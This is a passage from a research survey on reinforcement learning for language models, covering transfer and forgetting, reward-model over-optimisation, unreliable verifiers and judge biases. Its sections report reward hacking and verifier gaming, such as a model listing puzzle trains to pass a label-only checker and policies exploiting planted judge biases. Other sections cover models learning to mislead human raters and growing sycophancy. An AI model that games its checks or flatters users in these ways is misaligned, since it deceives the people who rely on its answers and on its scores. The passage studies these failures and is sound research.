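Imitation also often uses less data, with one solution per problem, while GRPO learns from a whole group. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the amounts. Reinforcement learning on about 17,000 maths problems, with eight attempts at each, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per problem gave a smaller gain. Imitating as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,600, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,600 wrong solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed it.

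Surprisingly, a model can benefit from imitating a set of solutions even when 71% of them are wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the wrong solutions contain sound steps. They also found that larger sets of solutions covered more of the rarer methods, and that the trained models then used these methods on other subjects.

The source of the solutions mattered too. With one solution per problem, the model did better outside mathematics after training on solutions from its own reinforcement-trained version than on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. With the full number of solutions, a mixture of 90% from the reinforcement-trained version and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored about the same as reinforcement learning (42.6 against 42.5).

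So imitation can transfer as well as reinforcement learning does, but in these experiments the model that wrote most of the solutions had itself been trained with a reward. The averages also have the same weakness as the HaluEval score. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, about what guessing would give, and 45.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Much of that gain may come from learning to finish with a clearly marked answer.

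Hou and colleagues also cite work that attributes part of reinforcement learning's better transfer to its automatic focus on problems of medium difficulty. Their own results are consistent with this. Imitation transferred better when they removed the problems that the policy had never solved during reinforcement learning, even with a third less data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes filtering the data used for imitation, but for models that handle images.

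### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the difference in forgetting to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a task accepts any even digit, and the starting model answers 4 with a probability of 60%, 2 with 10%, and an odd digit with 30%. Since 2 and 4 earn the same reward, reinforcement learning ideally preserves their 6-to-1 ratio and ends at about 86% for 4 and 14% for 2. The KL divergence from the starting model is then −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the answer in every worked example is 2, imitation ends at 100% for 2, and the divergence is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Both models are now always right, but by this measure imitation has moved the model more than six times as far.

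Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for right-or-wrong rewards, under simplifying assumptions that a real neural network does not strictly meet. Training by policy gradient then converges to

the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among all policies with E[r] = 1

To test whether distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small network on a digit task much like the example and measured how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. They calculated this divergence by averaging over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, the divergence explained 71%.

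Three further tests support the explanation. When the researchers built digit labels as close as possible to the starting model's own answers, imitating them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating a reinforcement-trained model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers, without making its wrong ones less likely, behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved much like imitation. Whether a model keeps its old abilities therefore seems to depend on where the answers come from, which is evidence against attributing good transfer to the reward alone.

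A study of one model's internal activity also suggests that reinforcement learning can change little. Du and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's *features*, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to recognisable patterns. Training substantially changed only about ten of them. Most of those it strengthened related to layout, such as step breaks and the markers around formulas. Adding the strengthened features to the original model reproduced about 80% of the gain from training.

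The explanation has limits. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why moving further from the starting model causes more forgetting, and they did not test frontier models. On-policy training also does not always keep a model close enough to its starting point. When *Tulu 3* weakened the KL penalty, scores on other skills fell. Nor is staying close enough to cope with new wording. When Lin and colleagues added a KL penalty to imitation, it helped less with renamed moves than training on varied names did.

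### Two rules with the same score

Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem predicts that if two ways of answering earn the same reward, reinforcement learning will keep the model's original balance between them. This would help explain the card-game results. During training, always counting a king as 10 and reading its value from the prompt earned the same reward, so training did not push a model that already read the prompt to stop doing so. But the same tendency does harm when the model's easiest way to earn the reward is a shortcut.

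*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a general rule for the direction. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The answer "train 0 goes east" also gives the right direction for both trains, so a verifier that checks only the directions accepts it, although it can't be used on a new train.

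On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, took this shortcut 184 times out of 250 (74%). The full GPT-5 took it once. GPT-5 Mini took it on 59 of these puzzles when set to reason at length and on none when set to reason briefly, though longer reasoning also raised its share of genuine solutions from 8% to 44%. Models trained without verifiable rewards never took the shortcut, but Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

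They detected the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars and retesting the same answer. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. Using this check as the reward discourages the policy from listing trains, whereas a reward based only on labels encourages it. For example, if one of eight attempts finds the rule, three list the trains and four fail, a verifier that checks only labels gives the rule and each list an advantage of +1. With renaming, the rule gets +2.65 and each list gets −0.38.

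Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. In the run that checked labels, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the score under renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap between them was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the run that used renaming as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

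This result supports Pan and colleagues' claim more directly than any comparison with imitation, because only the reward differed, and it determined whether the model kept looking for rules or drifted into listing. But it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, and the remedy requires knowing which changes should leave a correct answer correct. For imitation, varying the names of the moves in the Sokoban training data had the same effect. In both cases, training had to include examples on which the shortcut fails.

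### Changing only the reward

Very few studies change the reward while keeping the model and data fixed, then test the model on other tasks. Helff and colleagues changed only the reward, but they tested the models on the same kind of puzzle used in training. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different rates of verifier error, three times at each rate. The average over six benchmarks was 48.4 with a clean reward, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. These losses are small, but the averages don't show whether they were larger on tasks less like the training data.

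Gupta and Joshi report a much larger loss in their review. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned from a rule-based checker with added errors, some of them tied to the format of the answer. Its score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. The model was learning from its own answers, so on-policy training evidently does not protect other abilities when the reward is bad enough. This result comes from a single model, and the drop does not necessarily mean that it forgot any science, because the errors tied to format may have taught it to present its answers badly.

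## Does a reward stay reliable as the model being trained changes?

The tests of transfer so far gave the policy new tasks. Each training run also gives the reward model unfamiliar inputs, because it learns from comparisons between answers that an earlier model wrote and then scores answers from a policy that changes with each update. Every reward model scores some answers too high and others too low. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy moves towards the answers that the reward model overestimates.

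*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which a small reward model picked the answer it scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a much larger reward model's scores as the true ones. Out of 10 answers, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the large model scored at 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it badly overrated at 0.90, compared with the large model's −0.34.

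Part of this is ordinary noise. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by half as much as the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues prove that noise of this kind can't make true quality fall while the score rises, yet in their experiments quality did fall. They attribute this mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, where its scores are less closely related to quality.

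### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring the fall with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. It marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. *Proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these pairs. The researchers then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO and tracked the gold score. The results fitted this curve:

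R(d) = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient a governs the early gains, and b governs how soon the curve bends down. At the peak the slope, a − b × log d − b, is zero, which gives

d at the peak = e^(a/b − 1)

gain at the peak = b × (d at the peak)

The table works this out for two proxies with invented coefficients. Both have a = 1.

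| d | KL divergence | Gain if b = 0.40 | Gain if b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.13 |
| 6.41 | 41.0 | 1.65 | 2.24 (peak) |
| 12.18 | 148.4 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

With b = 0.40, the policy performs best at a KL divergence of about 20, and at 148 it is no better than before training. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Lowering b to 0.35 raises peak performance by a quarter and doubles the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

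In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so they gave much the same early gains as small ones but stayed useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a clear difference, but making four passes over the same ones made none. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they had expected. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

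A slightly different curve, d × (a − b × d), fitted the results for picking the best of n answers. The researchers chose it from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model stands in for human judgement, so the curve leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they actually want.

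*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

The second extension concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

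gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence the trainer allows, σ the spread of the true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm of the data sets the limit, so once K is the larger, moving the policy further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Adding data raises the limit only slowly because of the logarithm. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

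To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gain closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noise-free labels, although plain log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so it is still unclear whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning. Since p is unknown in practice, a trainer can use the rule to decide how the KL budget should grow with the data, but not how large the budget should be.

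### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

A reward model with a low b keeps working on answers unlike those it learned from. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 69 distribution shifts. In each, a reward model learned from one kind of instruction and then judged answers to another. Some results looked excellent. For example, a LLaMA-30B model trained to judge Python programs picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

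But the reward models had often not learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction. In one set of tests, the prompt mentioned a reward, such as $100, for answering wrongly, and reward models often scored the wrong answer higher. They tended to favour text to which a language model assigns high probability, which works only when good answers also read like ordinary text, as they do in most tests. On the 15 hardest shifts, several methods beat ordinary fine-tuning but were still near or below chance on six. These models are old, but the result is still a reason to distrust a single impressive transfer score.

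More recent reward models fail on much smaller changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to a standard benchmark, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, none of which should change which answer is better. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and some fell below chance. In the benchmark's maths problems, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two layouts could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeated these tests on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen models. It attributes such failures to formatting cues and other incidental patterns in the training data.

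Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat questions, editing the inputs then reduced accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6. However, its accuracy on the original wording fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, and on safety questions it was less accurate than the ordinary reward model even on edited inputs. It still helped in use, leading to outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons.

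As a policy learns, its wording changes and its mistakes become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen2.5-72B model judged maths solutions without seeing the answers. It caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect. Stronger models make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason from it consistently.

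A verifier that catches only 0.17 of wrong answers would be very poor for training. Its Youden's index J can't exceed that share, even if it accepts every right answer. If its errors were random, learning would take about six times as long as with a perfect verifier, but a verifier that accepts wrong answers because they look like good reasoning is not making random errors. A stronger judge may not help much, since GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the models they judged got stronger. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different points in its training, so their results suggest that a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 could happen during a training run but don't show that it does.

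There is some evidence from training runs that a reward can become less reliable as the model changes, though this is not inevitable. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cui and colleagues in which a process reward model that was not updated lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. In another study they review, a judge scored medical answers against rubrics during training. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend.

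### When the policy supplies its own reward

If the policy's most frequent answer counts as correct, every change in the policy also changes the reward. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and eight attempts give 15, 15, 12, 9, 20, 7, 31 and 4. Majority voting wrongly rewards the two 15s and wrongly gives the 12 no reward, but it rightly gives the other five none. Five of the eight rewards are correct, although the majority answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a real case in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct.

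Training then makes the answer 15 more common. When all eight attempts give 15, the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 1, but every reward is incorrect.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how fast a majority-vote reward can push a policy towards its majority answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, measured from the current policy, the optimal update multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the answer starts at 40%, its probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three such updates. Real updates cover only part of each step, but they raise the answer's probability whether it is right or wrong. Rewards for the policy's own confidence similarly make the model's most likely answer even more likely, which helps on problems where that answer is right.

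When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 maths problems, majority voting at first did as well as training on the true answers, or better, but performance then fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. Tuning only delayed the failure, and the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Other self-generated rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because each extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text.

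Over 600 training steps, majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the policy only locally. After training on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512. Stability on small sets suits *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though that model may have seen the problems before.

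The votes probably didn't teach these models much mathematics. When He et al. trained a Qwen model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, its scores on two other tests still improved. As with the gains from random rewards, which also appeared in a Qwen model, training seems to have brought out an existing skill. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which accuracy was flat or rising while the models lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%.

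How long training continues before it fails depends heavily on the starting model. With the same majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. These results suggest that the base model matters as much as the reward, at least when the reward comes from the model itself.

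### Why a little outside checking goes a long way

A majority vote can't establish whether the winning answer is right. The vote already scores all eight attempts correctly if that answer is right. If it is wrong, a single check of the answer 15 is enough to withhold every wrong reward. Outside checking is therefore most useful where the policy is confidently wrong, and the vote can score the rest.

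Studies that Gupta and Joshi review fit this explanation. Supplying true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The Lean proofs in JURY-RL, which also check only the majority answer, worked about as well as true answers. Even an inaccurate check can help if it is used only to weight the votes. In one study, only 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by a tool-based verifier were right, yet weighting votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer it rejected made results worse.

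The model being trained can sometimes check its own answers, provided that checking is a different and easier task than answering. He et al. tested this with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dipped as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered while true performance kept rising. The method worked better with an instruction-tuned model, and the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

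Occasional checks are less effective once a policy has found a reliable way to fool the usual verifier. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to make an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the policy kept using the trigger that fooled the usual verifier.

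### Keeping the reward reliable

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as it does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, but the penalised ones had a higher proxy score. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and a small, well-aimed change can exploit a reward model while adding little KL divergence. He and colleagues included the penalty in their tuning, but majority voting still failed as a reward. DeepSeek's brief use of preference rewards at the end of R1's training follows the same logic as stopping early. Both require knowing roughly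 when true performance peaks, which the proxy score doesn't show.

Ensembles combine several reward models or judges, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, all three accept only 0.1%. But if all three accept the same 10%, the extra judges don't help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem both for one verifier run repeatedly and for related verifiers with shared blind spots. It recommends measuring a verifier on the generator's own errors, because a verifier that catches random mistakes may miss the ones the generator makes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges overlap so much that they provide only about two independent votes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward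 hacking but don't eliminate it.

Another option is to retrieve similar cases that people have already judged and show them to the reward model with the new answer. This assumes that such cases exist and that similar-looking answers deserve similar scores. Both assumptions are weakest for answers the reward model is likely to misjudge. When a policy finds a new way to score well, people will have judged few answers like the ones it produces, and a polished wrong proof may closely resemble a correct one.

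Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers deals with the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the gold score. For the first proxy in the table, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to about 3.03. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good near the new policy as the first was near the old one. That assumption may not hold, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.

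Retraining can also leave new gaps. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, retrained a judge on short texts that had fooled it. During later policy training, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found texts that still fooled retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Updating the scorer is not enough to keep a reward reliable if the new information comes only from the policy. In one experiment with a confidence reward, the policy exploited a frozen scorer by about step 100, but did not exploit a scorer that changed along with it during the full 150 steps. In longer runs in other experiments, scorers that changed with the policy also collapsed.

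## How do the biases of human and AI judges pass into the model and its scores?

A policy can learn a judge's biases even when its answers look like those the judge has seen before. People and language models both favour some features that have little to do with quality, such as a confident tone, and a reward built on their judgements favours those features too. Training then makes them more common in the policy's answers. If a similar judge tests the finished model, they also raise its score.

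Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a biased judge's score as

biased score = fair score + α × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus. If every answer in a group has the feature, the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. But suppose a group contains eight equally good answers and two of them have the feature. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, exactly as if the two had been the only right answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this holds however small the bonus is. A slight bias therefore does most harm on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

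### Position and length

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a pair. Researchers measure it by swapping the answers, or by shuffling them and checking whether one position wins too often. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. All nine chose answer A too often, although the order was random and the prompt warned against position bias.

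This evidence comes from a test, and training is unlikely to amplify position bias because a policy can't choose where its answer appears. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons and picks the better answer in the rest. If the order is random, the better answer still wins 90% of the time, so the bias only adds noise. A fixed order is worse because it favors one model. If two models are equally good and one always comes first, that model wins 60% of the comparisons.

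Researchers can measure length bias by padding an answer without adding anything useful and checking whether its score rises. The bias seems to be fading in newer judges. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, and found that judges' preference for longer answers had weakened but not disappeared.

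Training can still make answers longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with a judge and a rubric. The answers became much longer, and longer answers met more of the criteria. The reward clearly favoured length, but the judge may not have been biased, because a longer answer can cover more of the rubric.

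### Self-preference and persuasive style

Self-preference means a judge rates its own answers more highly than they deserve. Measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality, such as human ratings, because a strong model's answers may be better. Pan and colleagues name self-preference as a weakness of AI feedback, and it seems to persist in stronger models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. In Queen and Zou's tests, self-preference was one of only three findings, out of 50, that had grown stronger.

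These are tests of judges, so they don't show that a policy learns to write like its judge. The risk is still worth avoiding, since researchers often choose a judge from the policy's own family. Wang, Hao and colleagues, for example, trained a Qwen policy with a Qwen judge.

There is much better evidence that training amplifies a judge's preference for persuasive style. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four known biases in a judge so that they could track the bonus separately from the fair score. Depending on the bias, the judge added 0.5 for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, general instructions and health questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

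On the health questions, training with the unbiased judge raised the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. Since only the reward differed, the result supports Pan and colleagues' view that reward design matters a great deal. However, a planted bonus may be larger and more consistent than most natural biases.

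The policy exploited a bias sooner if the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers. On the general instructions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began only at step 478. Wang, Hao and colleagues think that rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever features appear in them. If so, biases towards features that are common in good answers are the hardest to keep out of a policy. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly.

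Judges also have natural biases of this kind. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to an answer that offers empty assurances or generic safety advice instead of the required content. Such answers are more polished than the empty answers that some judges accept.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people without making the model better at its tasks. A rise in approval after such training is therefore weak evidence that the answers have improved. Later work found that models can also learn to deceive AI judges, including judges not used in their training.

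### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to the people who compare answers for RLHF. These raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Reward models trained on such comparisons had similar preferences.

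A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the policy. Suppose that, of two equally good answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Without a KL penalty, the policy gets the highest reward by always agreeing. With a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(ln(1.5)/0.1), or about 58. A policy that agreed half the time before training would agree 98% of the time afterward.

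Users' preference for praise seems to have passed into OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model a few days after release because users complained that it praised all their ideas, even harmful ones. According to Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (2026, in Russian), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes in training. The case matters because it involved a frontier model and real users, but the explanation comes from the developer and not from a controlled comparison.

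The reward can't be the whole explanation, because base models already show some deference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after various stages of training. It used multiple-choice questions to measure how much a user's claim changed the odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Counting changed answers can mislead. If one model favours the right option over a wrong one by 6 to 1 and another by 45 to 1, and the user's claim divides both odds by ten, the first model changes its answer and the second doesn't, although the claim influenced them equally.

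When the claim came with the question, every base model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. This preference is not entirely a fault, since deferring to an expert is often sensible. Training changed the strength of the preference but not the models' ranking of the sources.

When the user merely expressed doubt about an answer the models had already given, base models mostly kept it, while every model with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. This was true even when Yao and colleagues compared answers that the models held equally firmly. When the user named another option, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as doubtful ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than reconsidering the evidence.

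Some of the models that gave in had been trained only to imitate worked answers, with no preference reward. Imitation can therefore also teach models to give in, although the imitated answers may have come from models trained on preferences. Blank and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that giving in increases mainly during preference training. Together, the results suggest that pretraining makes models defer to sources, while later training teaches them to give in, a habit that preference rewards probably strengthen.

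Queen and Zou's study, the source of Gubailovsky's headline about growing flattery, found that newer models tailored their praise to the user's preferences more strongly but had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had also largely disappeared. Invented references had become rare, whereas in 2023, 55% of the references in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. One possible reason for the uneven change is that developers can check a reference or a factual answer but have no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves. Queen and Zou compared finished models, so their results can't show whether the reward caused any of these changes.

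### Judge error and rubric error

Rubrics are meant to make judges rely less on a general impression. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, traces rubrics to educational testing, where separate criteria helped to counter the *halo effect*, in which one good quality influences the rest of a grade.

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric itself is flawed, and a better judge can fix only the first problem. In the earlier drug-interaction rubric, advising a visit to a doctor earns 3 of the 10 points. A judge who awards those points to an answer that only tells the reader to "stay safe" has misapplied the rubric. The rubric itself is flawed because an answer that meets all three criteria correctly earns all 10 points even if it also recommends a dangerous dose.

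Mahmoud and colleagues separated judge error from rubric error. They trained policies with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other training settings the same. To detect judge error, they had three frontier models from different developers apply the same rubrics to the same answers, and counted newly awarded credit as wrong only if all three rejected it. To detect rubric error, they asked judges to compare, without a rubric, answers from before and after training.

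| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credit before training, medical (share of all decisions) | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrong share of new credit, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credit, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical (7-point scale, no rubric) | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science (7-point scale, no rubric) | −1.65 | −0.31 |

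The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge similarly. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Such decisions can be difficult even for capable models. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

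Yet training with the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. In the medical run, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the base model on 78.4%. Training made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria for correctness or omission that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also contained more false claims.

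The judges without a rubric were also language models, so they may have had their own biases. But the best-known bias, a preference for length, would have favoured the trained policy's longer answers, which makes the judges' verdict more convincing. The experiment is less conclusive about the cause, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting and did not try a rubric with a different balance.

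One obvious remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that allows for this:

reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

If the drug rubric also gives 5 points for making no false medical claims, an accurate answer that meets the other criteria scores 15/15, and the one with the dangerous dose scores 10/15. The judge then has to know whether each claim is true, which is harder than checking whether the answer mentions something. A rubric also can't list every way an answer might be bad.

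The survey describes other approaches, such as giving no reward unless an answer meets every criterion, or updating the rubric as the policy finds new ways to satisfy it. Basing the rubric on a reference answer also helps. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers.

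### When similar judges train and test the model

A second judge is a poor check if it shares the first one's blind spots, and Kohli is the source of the estimate that nine frontier judges provide only about two independent votes. The panel had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If c is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

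k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

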